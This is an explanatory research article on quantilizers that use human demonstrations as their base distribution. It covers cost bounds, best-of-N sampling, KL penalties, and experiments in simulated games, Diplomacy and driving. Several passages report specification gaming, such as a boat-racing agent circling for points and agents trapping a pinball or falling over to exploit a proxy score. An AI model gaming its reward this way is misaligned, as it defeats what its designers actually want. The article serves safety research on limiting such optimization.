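# Human demonstrations as the base distribution for a quantilizer

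## What is a quantilizer, and what does its base distribution do?

A quantilizer is a proposed kind of AI agent that ranks the actions in a trusted probability distribution by some score, then picks at random from the best-scoring fraction rather than choosing the best action it can find. Jessica Taylor, a research fellow at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that works on the theory of safe AI, introduced the design in *Quantilizers: A Safer Alternative to Maximizers for Limited Optimization*, a 2016 paper for AAAI's workshop on *AI, Ethics, and Society*.

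The trusted distribution is called the base distribution, and any safety guarantees the design provides are relative to it. According to MIRI's *New paper*, which announced the work, one candidate is human behavior, with each action weighted by the probability that a person would take it.

### The trouble with maximizing a proxy

People who build an AI system can rarely write down everything they want from it, so they give it a proxy utility, a score that roughly tracks what they want. The system then looks for actions that score well. Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, describes a program that learned by trial and error to play the boat-racing game Coastrunners. The program got its highest score by steering the boat in a small circle, hitting the same boost again and again, and never finished the race.

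A slightly wrong score need not lead to this. Suppose the proxy is off by at most ε for every policy the system could adopt. Then the policy with the highest proxy score is at most 2ε worse than the best policy, because the proxy can overrate the first by at most ε and underrate the second by at most ε. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) presents this bound and explains why it offers little reassurance. Designers know at most that the error is small on the examples they tested. A maximizer searches far beyond those examples, and an unusually high score is often high because of an error. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (2026) therefore measures misalignment as the average gap between proxy and true reward over the situations and actions that the trained policy reaches.

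A quantilizer can limit the harm that the proxy leaves out, even when we don't know what that harm is.

### The definition, and a case worked by hand

Write D(a) for the probability of action a under the base distribution and U(a) for its proxy utility, and choose a fraction q between 0 and 1. List the actions from the highest U to the lowest, and go down the list adding up their base probabilities until the total reaches q. The quantilizer's probabilities Q(a) are then:

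- D(a)/q for every action that lies wholly inside the top q;
- whatever probability is left over for the one action that straddles the boundary;
- zero for everything below.

When q = 1, the quantilizer reproduces the base distribution. As q shrinks toward zero, it becomes a maximizer restricted to actions with nonzero probability under the base distribution. A quantilizer also needs a rule for actions with equal scores. Carey allows any order among them, while *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022) divides the probability at the boundary among tied actions in proportion to their base probabilities.

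The fraction q is a fraction of the base distribution's probability, not of the number of actions on the list. Adding a thousand near-copies of a dangerous plan to the list would change nothing, as long as the copies shared the probability that the base distribution gave to the original.

MIRI's announcement gives the example of an agent told to make money on the stock market, whose score doesn't account for a market crash. Here is an invented version with ten trading plans. Each plan's base probability is how often a human trader would choose it, its proxy score is its profit, and its hidden cost is the damage it does to everyone else.

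| Plan | Base probability | Proxy score | Hidden cost | Quantilizer's probability (q = 0.2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 | 100 | 500 | 0.05 |
| 2 | 0.04 | 60 | 10 | 0.20 |
| 3 | 0.05 | 50 | 4 | 0.25 |
| 4 | 0.06 | 45 | 5 | 0.30 |
| 5 | 0.10 | 40 | 1 | 0.20 |
| 6 | 0.14 | 35 | 0 | 0 |
| 7 | 0.15 | 25 | 0 | 0 |
| 8 | 0.15 | 15 | 10 | 0 |
| 9 | 0.15 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 0.15 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Plans 1 to 4 hold 0.16 of the base probability, so all four fall inside the top fifth and each becomes five times as likely. Only 0.04 of Plan 5's 0.10 falls inside the top fifth, so its probability rises to 0.20.

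A maximizer always takes plan 1, for a profit of 100 and a hidden cost of 500. The human trader averages a profit of 25 and a hidden cost of 7.5. The quantilizer averages a profit of 51 and a hidden cost of 29.7. If profit and hidden cost are in the same units, the trader nets 17.5, the quantilizer nets 21.3, and the maximizer loses 400.

The result depends heavily on q. At q = 0.05 the quantilizer picks plan 1 a fifth of the time and nets −40 on average. At q = 0.4 it nets 28.75, better than at 0.2. But finding the best q requires the hidden-cost column, which designers do not have.

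### The cost bound

What designers do have is a ceiling, and it takes two lines to derive. By construction no action becomes more than 1/q times as likely as it was:

Q(a) ≤ D(a)/q for every action a.

Multiply both sides by the hidden cost C(a), which for now is never negative, and add up over all the actions:

expected C under Q ≤ (1/q) × expected C under D.

This is the cost bound. According to MIRI's announcement, choosing from the top 10 percent costs at most 10 times what the base distribution costs, and choosing from the top 1 percent costs at most 100 times as much. In the trading example, the bound is 7.5/0.2 = 37.5. The actual cost is lower, at 29.7, mainly because some of the human trader's hidden cost comes from plan 8, which scores too low for the quantilizer ever to choose. If all of the hidden cost came from the top fifth, the quantilizer's cost would equal the bound.

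The derivation doesn't depend on what the harm is or how large any single harm can get. It limits the quantilizer's expected harm only relative to the base distribution's, so if the base distribution is dangerous on average, a limit of five times its expected harm doesn't guarantee that the quantilizer is safe.

The same inequality separates quantilizing from the older idea of satisficing, which means settling for any action whose score clears some threshold. One objection to satisficing is that building and running a maximizer is a very effective way to clear a threshold. If people would do that once in a million cases, a quantilizer with q = 0.1 and a base distribution matching their behavior does it at most once in a hundred thousand. MIRI's announcement applies the same reasoning to perverse solutions, such as lowering the cancer rate by raising the rate of some other fatal illness. Such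 a plan might score very well, but a quantilizer will rarely choose it if its base probability is low enough.

### Taylor's optimality theorem

Many other schemes could mix caution with ambition, but Taylor justifies the quantilizer with a theorem that no strategy with the same guarantee on hidden cost achieves more proxy utility.

Suppose designers know only that hidden cost is never negative and that its average under the base distribution D is at most k. In the worst case for a strategy S, the average under D is exactly k and all the hidden cost falls on the action with the largest ratio S(a)/D(a), the one whose probability S increases by the largest factor. The average hidden cost under S is then k times that ratio. To guarantee that this average is never more than k/q, S must make no action more than 1/q times as likely as it is under D.

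The policy that maximizes proxy utility under that cap gives the best-scoring action all the probability the cap allows, then does the same for the next best, and so on until the probabilities sum to 1. This policy is a quantilizer with fraction q.

Suppose a cautious designer rejects plan 1 in the trading table as bizarre and has the system always take plan 4, which is profitable and not especially rare. The system is then about 17 times (1/0.06) as likely to take plan 4 as a human is. Knowing only that humans' average hidden cost is 7.5, the designer has to allow for a hidden cost of 125 in return for a profit of 45. The quantilizer earns 51 and has a worst-case hidden cost of 37.5.

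Carey is more critical of methods that maximize a weighted sum of the proxy score and a bonus for resembling the demonstrations, because such a method may settle on one action. When actions vary continuously, any single action has base probability zero, so the ratio of the method's probability to the base probability is infinite and the guarantee fails. It also fails for any strategy that gives some probability to an action the base distribution never takes.

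The theorem concerns what can be guaranteed when designers know almost nothing about where the harm lies, so it is easy to oversell. Designers who know more can do better without contradicting it. If they knew that the harm was confined to the top 1 percent, they could cut that off as well and sample from the next 20 percent. In the example, this would earn a profit of 48 at a hidden cost of 4.75, far better than the plain quantilizer.

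### Why hidden benefits have to be limited

The derivation assumed that hidden cost is never negative. But people often do things with a negative hidden cost, meaning a benefit that the proxy fails to score. The bound can still hold, but only if these hidden benefits have a limit. Hidden harms need no limit, which may seem backwards for a safety guarantee.

The reason is that large benefits can cancel out large harms in an average. Suppose a person has a 1 percent chance of taking an action with a hidden harm of 1,000 and a 1 percent chance of taking one with a hidden benefit of 1,000. Counting benefits as negative harm, the average hidden harm is zero, and multiplying it by 1/q, which is five when q = 0.2, still gives zero. But if the harmful action scores in the top fifth and the beneficial one does not, a quantilizer with that q takes the harmful action 5 percent of the time and never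 takes the beneficial one, so its expected hidden harm is 50.

Carey handles this by treating the designer's true aim as the sum of an explicit reward, which is the proxy utility, and an implicit reward, which is the negative of the hidden cost. Demonstrations are *k-adequate* if their average hidden cost is at most k. The idea is that a teacher may leave a requirement out of the instructions, provided that the teacher's own conduct respects it. Because the condition applies to the average and not to each demonstration, the human trader in the table is 7.5-adequate despite the occasional catastrophe in plan 1.

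If no action has a hidden benefit greater than c, Carey proves that the bound becomes:

expected C under Q ≤ k/q + (1/q − 1) × c.

This follows from adding c to every hidden cost so that none is negative, applying the original bound, and then subtracting c. The quantilizer is still optimal in this setting. But the extra term can be large. In the example with harms and benefits of 1,000, the formula allows an expected hidden cost of 4,000.

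Carey then drops the assumption, limiting harms to c but leaving benefits unlimited. The best guarantee now comes from either maximizing the proxy, which secures the top score minus c, or copying the base distribution exactly, which secures its average score minus k. Carey's theorem as printed puts every strategy's guarantee below both figures, but the proof shows only that no guarantee can exceed the larger one, which is enough for the conclusion. An intermediate quantilizer can guarantee less than either. Suppose harms in the trading example are capped at 500 and plan 10 has a hidden benefit large enough to offset a harm of 500 on every other plan. The quantilizer never takes plan 10, so it can guarantee only 51 − 500 = −449, compared with −400 for the maximizer and 17.5 for imitation.

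If harms and benefits are both unlimited, exact imitation is the only strategy with any guarantee. Any other strategy takes some action more often than the base distribution does and another less often, so the adversary can assign a vast harm to the first action and a balancing benefit to the second. Strictly, even an imitator with small errors has no guarantee.

A quantilizer needs a task on which people do only a modest amount of good that the score doesn't measure. That condition seems easier to defend for running a trading desk for a month than for an agent acting freely in the world, whose actions have lasting consequences, both good and bad.

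### Best-of-N sampling and KL divergence

A pure quantilizer requires knowing where the top fraction q begins. Language model engineers routinely use a simpler procedure, best-of-N sampling, which draws N candidates from a reference model and keeps the highest-scoring one.

Best-of-N sampling obeys the same bound, with N in place of 1/q. It can select an action a only if at least one of the N draws produces a, and the chance of that is at most N × D(a). The exact probability also gives this bound. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) show in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* that if no two actions have the same score, best-of-N selects a with probability Fᴺ − Gᴺ, where F is the chance that a single draw scores no higher than a, and G is the chance that it scores lower. Since F − G = D(a) and neither F nor G exceeds 1, Fᴺ − Gᴺ is at most N × D(a).

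For the ten trading plans, best-of-5 gives an average profit of 47.1 and a hidden cost of 28.2. The quantilizer with q = 0.2 has the same ceiling of 37.5 on hidden cost and earns more, 51, as the optimality theorem implies. Best-of-5 earns slightly less because all five draws are sometimes mediocre plans.

Research on language models usually uses a different measure of distance from the reference model, KL divergence. The KL divergence of Q from D is the average of log(Q(a)/D(a)) over all actions, weighted by how often Q takes each one. It is asymmetric, and it grows large when Q favors actions that are very unlikely under D. Every action a quantilizer keeps has the ratio 1/q, so the divergence is log(1/q), or about 1.6 (in natural logarithms) at q = 0.2. The divergence is slightly lower if an action straddles the boundary, as plan 5 does.

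Beirami and colleagues prove that log N − (N − 1)/N is only an upper bound on the KL divergence of best-of-N from the base distribution, though many papers have treated it as exact. The bound is sometimes very loose. With two equally likely outputs, for example, the divergence never exceeds log 2, while the formula grows without limit as N increases. Mroueh (2024), in *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models*, extends the upper bound to more realistic reward functions and to infinite sets of outputs.

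A low KL divergence is a weaker assurance than the cost bound, because it limits only the average log-ratio between the policy's probabilities and the base distribution's, while the cost bound limits the largest. For example, a policy could copy the base distribution except that it gives a 1 percent chance to an action with a base probability of one in a billion. Its KL divergence would be about 0.15, less than a tenth of the quantilizer's. But the action would be ten million times as likely, and if the hidden cost is concentrated there, the expected cost would grow by the same factor.

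Mroueh's results show when the average is good enough. If extreme rewards are very rare under the reference model (sub-Gaussian tails), the expected reward can move by at most a multiple of the square root of the KL divergence. The same bound would apply to a hidden cost whose extreme values were equally rare. It is risky to assume this about catastrophes, and the quantilizer's bound does not require that assumption.

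### Behavior cloning

A base distribution of human behavior has to be estimated, because nobody knows the probability that people would take each possible action. The standard method is behavior cloning. Researchers record demonstrators, the people whose conduct serves as training data, and store each situation with the action the person took in it. They then train a model by supervised learning to predict the action from the situation. Sampling from the model's predictions gives an imitator, which can propose actions in situations that are not in the recordings.

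An engineer can quantilize with such a model in two ways. One is to clone all the demonstrations and apply best-of-N sampling to the imitator's proposals. The other is to rank the demonstrations by proxy utility and clone only the top fraction, as Carey did in experiments on simple simulated games. Either way, the cost bound applies directly to the distribution that training produced, which may differ from the human one.

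## Why anchor it to human behavior, and which humans' behavior counts?

The cost bound is useful only if the base distribution's expected hidden cost is low. But a low cost isn't enough, because an agent that pressed random keys on a computer would rarely do much harm or anything useful.

Suppose the task is to type one ten-character command. An agent that draws each character at random from the 26 letters and the space bar types that command about once in 200 trillion tries. A quantilizer built on this agent needs a q of about one in 200 trillion to pick the command reliably, and the bound then allows up to 200 trillion times the agent's hidden cost. A person who knows the job might type the same command one time in five. With q = 0.2, a quantilizer built on that person can type it every time, and the bound allows only five times the person's hidden cost.

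Suppose the plans that score well enough for the task have a total base probability of p. A quantilizer with q = p always picks one of them, and its average hidden harm is at most k/p, where k is the average hidden harm under the base distribution. Designers therefore want a low k and a high p. Human behavior is an obvious place to look for both, although the rate of harm varies a lot between activities.

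### Values nobody wrote down

*Explained Simply: Quantilizers* says that a person told to calculate as many digits of pi as possible within a year will do "reasonable" things towards that goal. Someone given this job might rent a few servers. Almost nobody would take over a hospital's computers, and the person giving the instruction would not think to forbid it.

*Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, a 2016 MIRI research agenda by Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues, gives a similar example. A team wants plans for finding a cure for Parkinson's disease. The team might approve of a plan to rent computing power and search through possible remedies, but not of one that multiplies robotic laboratories and damages the biosphere. Naive attempts to write "without doing anything drastic" into a formal objective usually reward something unintended.

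A quantilizer can work without a definition of "drastic" if the people in its base distribution almost never choose the destructive laboratories. It doesn't matter whether conscience, law, or habit stops them, or whether they never think of the plan.

A quantilizer requires data only on how often people take each action, not on why they take it. This is an advantage over inverse reinforcement learning, which infers people's goals from their behavior and then pursues those goals. As Taylor and colleagues point out, that method falsely assumes that demonstrators are optimizing a reward function, when people are often irrational, ill-informed, incompetent and immoral. However, a quantilizer's base distribution still includes incompetent and immoral actions as often as people commit them.

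Human conduct also has a long record, so designers can estimate its average harm by dividing total losses by the number of decisions, without first listing everything that could go wrong. This works poorly for rare catastrophes. If a disaster happens once in a million decisions, a record of a hundred thousand decisions has about a 90 percent chance of containing no disasters.

*Quantile Filtered Imitation Learning* (2021) applies similar reasoning to training from a fixed set of recorded decisions. The method estimates the value of each recorded action, discards those that fall below a chosen quantile for their situation, and clones the rest. One claimed benefit is safety in domains where engineers know the recorded behavior is safe but untried actions may not be. For most human activities, engineers would first have to establish that the recorded behavior is safe.

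Staying close to human behavior also keeps the quantilizer among ordinary actions, where designers are most likely to have tested the proxy.

### Training a model to imitate people

Taylor's original paper suggested learning the human distribution by training a generative model on people's actions, so that it produces new examples resembling them. MIRI described the resulting quantilizer as a compromise between a human and a maximizer, and as potentially more useful than "a digitized human" because its utility function could direct it to good outcomes in novel ways. People have since made human-like actions part of the design's definition, as in the entry *Quantilization* on LessWrong, a forum about rationality and AI. The entry describes quantilizers as more of a theoretical tool than something practical to build.

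In their 2016 agenda, Taylor and colleagues made imitation a separate research problem, which they called "robust human imitation". They started from systems that stop and consult a human operator when their training data leaves the right action unclear, then asked what would happen if a system's whole objective were to do what a trusted human would do after some time to think. Following the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano, they argue that a system that optimized this objective correctly would do no worse than the trusted human would with the system's capabilities.

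That assurance is weaker than it may seem, since a person who is trustworthy with ordinary abilities might not be with much greater ones. The target also differs from a record of ordinary behavior. For example, a trading desk's logs show what various traders did under time pressure, while the target is what a trusted trader would have done after thinking it over.

The agenda calls for a measurable objective on which better imitation always scores higher. The objective must not reward harmful ways of improving the imitation, such as performing brain surgery on the trusted human to learn what they would have done. The agenda proposes studying a system that answers questions as a particular person would, using a large collection of that person's earlier answers. A second system would try to tell the machine's answers from the person's, and the first would train to fool it. If the second system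 understood grammar but not content, the first would learn only to write grammatical answers. A quantilizer's base distribution would then be full of fluent plans that no competent person would propose.

They also doubted that imitation would scale. To imitate an engineer designing a new type of jet engine, a system might need a detailed psychological model of the engineer, which could be harder to learn than engineering itself.

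Language models later made the first step look much easier. In *Quantilizers and Generative Models*, Jermyn (2022) calls it "quite doable" to train a model on human text, tell it that it is a good person with a certain task, and let it describe how it intends to proceed. But human text is a poor record of human conduct, because people write novels, boasts and hypothetical plans, and don't write down most of what they do.

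Jermyn is also skeptical that quantilizing adds much to such a model. Finding a one-in-a-thousand plan takes about a thousand samples, and he suspects that training a bigger model for longer would gain the same ability more efficiently. He also argues that whatever makes the quantilizer more powerful than the underlying model makes it more dangerous. One reply to his post was that quantilizers are meant to be safer than other kinds of optimizer, not to make generative models safer, and that they are meant for tasks where the training distribution is safe and success doesn't require filtering very hard. The case for human anchoring therefore depends on comparing quantilizers with maximizers, and is much weaker when they are compared with plain imitation.

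### Where does the randomness come from?

A quantilizer needs several actions to choose among, and a very good model of a person might not supply them. In a 2019 comment on issue 48 of the *Alignment Newsletter*, Wei Dai asked whether a model that was really good at predicting people would assign nearly all the probability to one action. He also asked whether, if the model were less accurate, any remaining spread in its predictions would reflect the algorithm more than the human.

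Suppose the model gives one action a probability of 99 percent. A quantilizer with q = 0.1 can raise the combined probability of all other actions from 1 percent to at most 10 percent, so it takes the predicted action at least 90 percent of the time. For the quantilizer to choose other actions half the time, q has to be 0.02 or less. At that point, half of its choices come from the 1 percent of cases in which the person does something unusual or the model is wrong.

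Whether a person's action is nearly certain depends on the information given to the model. A model given only the fact that someone trades for a bank should predict a wide range of trades. If it is also given the trader's name, habits and morning reading, it should predict a narrower range. Both sets of predictions can be accurate, so "the human distribution" has no definite meaning until designers say which people and circumstances it averages over.

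Some of the spread in the demonstrations comes from one person acting differently at different times. The same trader, looking at the same screen, may buy different stocks on different days. Designers who trust that trader have most reason to trust this variation, though it includes the trader's mistakes and may leave the quantilizer few different actions to choose from.

Pooling demonstrations from many people brings in good ideas that any one of them would miss, but the quantilizer then selects among people as well as among plans. For example, if one trader in a thousand is a fraudster whose trades score highest, a quantilizer with q = 0.001 can end up imitating only the fraudster.

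Circumstances vary too. A trader who reads about a drought at breakfast may consider a trade they wouldn't otherwise have thought of. A model that averages over many mornings will give that trade some probability, even if the trader's response to what happens each morning is entirely predictable.

Finally, a model trained on too little data may spread its probability widely and give weight to actions that no human would take. Records of human behavior can't be used to estimate how harmful those actions would be. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (2024) addresses the problem that an optimizer can exploit this ignorance. Taylor and colleagues also consider a safety method unsatisfactory in the long term if it depends on a system's ignorance of something it could discover. If a quantilizer's range of choices came from the model's ignorance, that range would shrink each time the model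 improved.

A single probability doesn't show whether the person rarely takes an action or the model is uncertain about what the person does. If a model gives an action a 2 percent chance, the person may take it one time in fifty. Or the model may give equal weight to two hypotheses, one in which the person takes it 4 percent of the time and one in which the person never does. Taylor and colleagues describe learning methods that keep every hypothesis consistent with the data and treat disagreement among them as a sign of ambiguity. The same check would help here, provided that one of the hypotheses is roughly right.

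### Would varying the circumstances help?

Shah replied that he didn't have a great answer but offered a partial one. He could have taken many plans that he didn't, mostly because they never occurred to him, not because he had considered and rejected them. So a designer could vary the person's starting point and use the model to predict what the person would do each time. The variations might reorder a list of options, present it differently, make the person slightly warmer or colder, or have the person think of some random words first. The base probability of an action would be the share of variations that lead to it.

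This seems like the right kind of spread to add. Thinking of the word "coffee" might lead a trader to buy Brazilian bonds they had never considered, but almost no word would lead an honest trader to commit fraud. Since the spread comes from the variations, it needn't disappear as the model improves.

Shah pointed out that the method has problems in the worst case. If the decision is whether to wear a jacket, varying the temperature makes the decision worse, because the predicted action suits the imagined weather rather than the real weather. The variations have to be irrelevant to the merits of the choice, and judging this requires some understanding of the task. Reordering a list is nearly always harmless, but beyond that, Shah expected designers to need different variations in different domains.

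In routine work, varying how the options are presented gains nothing, because a competent person does the same thing regardless. The quantilizer merely imitates that person, which is safe enough. In open-ended work, the variations may have too much effect. If the designer uses a million random-word prompts and sets q to one in a million, the quantilizer keeps only the highest-scoring plan, which may well come from the prompt that most disturbed the trader's judgment. Designers would also lose much of the benefit of the long history of human behavior, because nobody has a record of how people behave under a million such prompts.

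Dai also mentioned that the human could deliberately act unpredictably to help the quantilizer, but wondered how. One way would be to write down twenty acceptable plans and pick one at random. Each plan would have a base probability of 0.05, and a quantilizer with q = 0.05 would pick the highest-scoring plan of the twenty. I think this is safer than random words, since the person has looked at every plan, but the quantilizer could never find a plan the person hadn't thought of.

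Another participant in the discussion suggested ignoring human behavior and giving more weight to actions with a smaller impact, as measured by some formula. This avoids the need for complicated models of humans. But designers would have to write the formula themselves, and it could leave things out just as the proxy does.

### Choosing the reference group

Suppose a household asks a quantilizer to reduce its winter heating bill, and the proxy utility is the money saved. The table gives invented figures for three possible groups of demonstrators, with q = 0.1. In the last three columns, each arrow points from the base probability to the quantilizer's.

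| Action | Saving ($) | Hidden cost ($) | One careful engineer | All heating engineers | General public |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bypass the gas meter | 900 | 3,000 | 0 → 0 | 0.001 → 0.01 | 0.01 → 0.10 |
| Seal every air vent, including the boiler's | 500 | 2,000 | 0 → 0 | 0.004 → 0.04 | 0.08 → 0.80 |
| Insulate the attic | 400 | 0 | 0 → 0 | 0.20 → 0.95 | 0.03 → 0.10 |
| Tune the boiler | 250 | 0 | 0.95 → 1 | 0.60 → 0 | 0.13 → 0 |
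| Turn down the thermostat | 100 | 30 | 0.05 → 0 | 0.195 → 0 | 0.75 → 0 |

With the careful engineer as its base, the quantilizer always tunes the boiler. With the whole profession, it usually insulates the attic, which the careful engineer never does. With the general public, it usually seals the vents, which risks carbon monoxide poisoning.

After subtracting hidden cost, the household gains $250 on average from the quantilizer built on the careful engineer and $299 from the one built on the profession, but loses $1,370 from the one built on the public. So a wider group can be better than one expert, up to a point. Designers can't use the proxy to find that point, because the average saving keeps rising as the group widens, from $250 for the engineer to $409 for the profession and $530 for the public.

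Narrowing the group of demonstrators is itself a kind of selection. If a group makes up a fraction p of a population, its members can be up to 1/p times as likely as the population to take a given action. If one in 500 members of the public is a heating engineer, a quantilizer built on engineers with q = 0.1 may take an action up to 5,000 times as often as the public does. That is fine if engineers are safer than other people at this task, but designers have to establish that separately.

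The same thing happens when a designer prompts a language model. Jermyn notes that a model asked to write as a good person may write as someone who only thinks they are good. Asking for a "good and extremely capable person" gives better plans but raises the odds of bad outcomes. For example, the model might write as a biologist whose very beneficial invention also happens to make engineered pandemics more likely. Neither prompt changes q, so a designer who looked only at q would miss the added risk.

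Demonstrators' incentives also matter. One example, from a discussion under Carey's *When to Use Quantilization* (2019), is hiring teachers at random from those whose performance exceeds some threshold. This works best if the pool contains only a limited amount of counterfeit performance, such as test scores that teachers raise by teaching to the test. If every teacher already exploits the measure as far as possible, the amount of counterfeit performance may not be limited. Where designers have a choice, they should probably prefer demonstrators who aren't paid according to the proxy.

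The choice of group also affects which harms designers can safely leave out of the score. In the heating example, they can leave out carbon monoxide if they rely on the careful engineer, who never seals the vents, but not if they rely on the public. If they subtract the $2,000 from the score for sealing vents, the quantilizer built on the public tunes the boiler 60 percent of the time and insulates the attic 30 percent of the time, and the household gains $60 on average. The remaining 10 percent of the time, it bypasses the gas meter, which the designers forgot to penalize.

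## What happened when optimizers were anchored to human data?

The most direct evidence on human-based quantilizers comes from Carey's 2019 experiments, which used records of people playing three simulated games. Each record is a trajectory, the sequence of situations and actions from one attempt. Carey trained the agents on a flawed proxy, then graded them on a true reward.

| Game | Human trajectories | Proxy utility | True reward | What a pure optimizer did |
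|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mountain Car | 901 | How far right the car is at each time step | Minus 1 for each time step before the finish | Stayed on the right-hand hill and never finished |
| Hopper (a one-legged robot) | 3,835 | Average forward lean | 1 plus distance moved, at each time step | Leaned forward and fell over |
| Video Pinball | 380 | In-game score | In-game score, minus a penalty for time the ball spends between two bumpers | Trapped the ball between the bumpers |

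Each quantilizer was trained to imitate only the top fraction q of the trajectories, ranked by proxy utility. The paper's methods section gives a range of 0.125 to 0.5 for q, but its results are for 0.5, 0.25, 0.1 and 0.01. Carey compared these agents with an imitator trained on all the trajectories and with a reinforcement learner, which maximized the proxy by trial and error.

The quantilizers beat the reinforcement learners on true reward in all three games, although no theorem guaranteed this. The result is less impressive than it sounds, since almost anything that resembles human play will do better than a robot that falls over, and Carey chose Video Pinball because players already knew about the bumper trick.

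Plain imitation was harder to beat. In Hopper, the quantilizers with larger q did about as well as the imitator, and the one with q = 0.01 did substantially better. In Mountain Car and Video Pinball, the quantilizers did somewhat worse than the imitator.

Video Pinball should have been the best case. Its proxy leaves out only a penalty, so there are no hidden benefits, and of the three games, Carey's version of the cost bound applies only to this one. Carey points out that the experiments depart from the theory in two ways. The theory assumes that the designer knows the base distribution, but Carey had only a sample of trajectories from it, and a model cloned from those trajectories only approximates the behavior in them.

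Both errors tend to grow as q shrinks, because less data is left. At q = 0.01, Carey had about 38 trajectories in Hopper, nine in Mountain Car, and four in Video Pinball, which is very little data for training a deep network that reads the screen. The proxy scores fit this explanation. They rose as q fell in Hopper and Mountain Car but showed no clear trend in Video Pinball, where selecting better games didn't reliably produce an agent that scored better. *Quantile Filtered Imitation Learning* treats choosing the quantile as a trade-off between bias and variance for much the same reason.

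The one clear success also has a problem, because Carey's Hopper agents took the average of the movements the model predicted at each joint instead of sampling from them. If a person pushes a joint forward half the time and backward the other half, the average is to hold it still, which that person never does. The cost bound does not apply to an agent that takes actions from outside its base distribution.

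### Using a penalty instead of a quantile

Engineers more often anchor an optimizer to human data with a penalty. They subtract λ times the policy's KL divergence from an imitator, where λ is a number they choose. For a single decision, the policy that maximizes the result has a simple form:

probability of action a is proportional to D(a) × exp(U(a)/λ).

A large λ keeps the policy near the base distribution D, and a small λ lets the proxy utility U dominate. This resembles a quantilizer, but without a fixed cap on how much more likely an action can become than it is under D.

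In the earlier example of ten trading plans, the penalized policy with λ = 21 has an average profit of 51, the same as the quantilizer with q = 0.2. But it picks the disastrous plan 1 about 21 percent of the time, compared with 5 percent for the quantilizer, and its average hidden cost is 109 instead of 29.7. Yet its KL divergence from the human trader is 0.71, about half of the quantilizer's 1.43.

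### Diplomacy

*Diplomacy* is a board game in which seven players compete for 34 supply centers on a map of Europe. They move simultaneously, and they can rarely win without cooperating. In the "no-press" version, they can communicate only through their moves.

*Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search* (Jacob, Wu and colleagues, 2021) introduced piKL, a planning method that penalizes KL divergence from a model that imitates human players. *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues, 2022) extended piKL to self-play, in which an agent trains against copies of itself. Two versions of the resulting agent, Diplodocus, played in a 200-game tournament with 62 people. Each game had one AI agent and six humans.

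The two versions of Diplodocus averaged 27 and 26 percent of the points, where an equal share would be about 14 percent. DORA, an agent that learned by self-play without human data, averaged 13 percent, even though the same approach had been superhuman in a two-player version of the game. DORA had learned conventions that worked only with copies of itself. The margins of error were too large to show that Diplodocus was better than the best humans.

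An anchor to human data apparently has to stay in place throughout training. Bakhtin and colleagues also trained an agent that began as a human imitator and then improved by self-play with no penalty. Its moves drifted away from human ones during training, while Diplodocus got stronger and still predicted human moves well.

However, Diplodocus was only lightly anchored when it chose its own moves, using λ = 0.0001 after the opening turn. By the formula above, raising a move's expected score by one percentage point then multiplies its odds over an alternative by e¹⁰⁰, though a second term in the algorithm dampens this. At λ = 0.1, the factor would be about 1.1. Diplodocus was therefore close to a maximizer choosing among a short list of plausible moves.

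The *Diplomacy* tournament shows that human data helps an optimizer cooperate with people. All three expert judges, who did not know which agent was which, named a version of Diplodocus as the agent they would most like to cooperate with. *DipLLM* (2025), a later agent built on a language model, reportedly surpasses the earlier agent Cicero with 1.5 percent as much training data. All these results measure performance and do not test safety against a flawed proxy, because the points in *Diplomacy* are the real objective.

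### Driving

Self-play driving agents have a similar problem with conventions. A group of identical agents could settle on driving on either side of the road, and they might pass each other much more closely than a person would find comfortable.

In *Human-compatible driving partners through data-regularized self-play reinforcement learning*, Cornelisse and Vinitsky (2024) trained an imitator on 30 minutes of human driving and penalized self-play agents for departing from it. The reward was 1 for reaching a destination and 0 otherwise. They tested one agent at a time in unseen traffic scenes where every other vehicle replayed a recorded human trajectory. The penalty cut the collision rate from 27.3 to 14.7 percent, about the same as the imitator's 14.4 percent. But the penalized agent reached its destination 76 percent of the time, compared with 44 percent for the imitator.

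In *SPACeR*, Chang, Rangesh and colleagues (2025) replaced the small imitator with a large model of human driving. Their agents scored 0.741 on a standard measure of realism, above ordinary self-play at 0.710 but below the best pure imitator at 0.766. Chang and colleagues mainly wanted realistic simulated traffic for testing other vehicles, and their agents ran about ten times as fast as the large imitators.

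The strongest safety result comes from Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues (2026), in *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data*. They trained anchored agents on half an hour of human driving and about 63 years of simulated experience. In 10,000 unseen scenes, these agents caused a collision 0.7 percent of the time, compared with 2.1 percent for ordinary self-play agents and 1.6 percent for an imitator trained on 52 days of driving. Using 30 hours of human data instead of 30 minutes made little difference to the anchored agents' collision rate.

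The driving experiments also measured the severity of crashes, which is the nearest thing in them to a hidden cost because the reward subtracted 1 for any collision, whether it was a scrape or a wreck. Of the crashes that ordinary self-play agents caused, 23.3 percent involved a change in speed of more than 15 miles per hour, the point at which the risk of serious injury rises substantially. For anchored agents, the figure was 2.0 percent. Multiplied by the number of crashes, these percentages imply that severe crashes fell from about 50 to about one.

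The likely reason is that ordinary agents rush. Reinforcement learning usually discounts later rewards, so an agent gains by arriving early. Ordinary agents took 38 time steps on average, while anchored ones took 64. People rarely rush like that when they drive, so the penalty made the anchored agents somewhat more restrained without an explicit rule against speeding, as advocates of human anchoring hope it will.

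The anchor also had drawbacks. It raised the rate of driving off the road from 0.6 to 1.4 percent. On the 200 hardest scenes, anchored agents caused collisions 2.1 to 2.8 percent of the time. The other vehicles mostly followed recordings and couldn't react, and Cornelisse and colleagues leave open how well the results would carry over to real roads.

Looking human also doesn't make an agent safe. The imitator trained on 52 days of data was more realistic than the anchored agents (0.755 against 0.725), but it caused more than twice as many collisions. *Learning to Drive in New Cities Without Human Demonstrations* (2026) relies less on local demonstrations, adapting agents to a city by self-play using only the city's map.

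### Penalties against reward hacking

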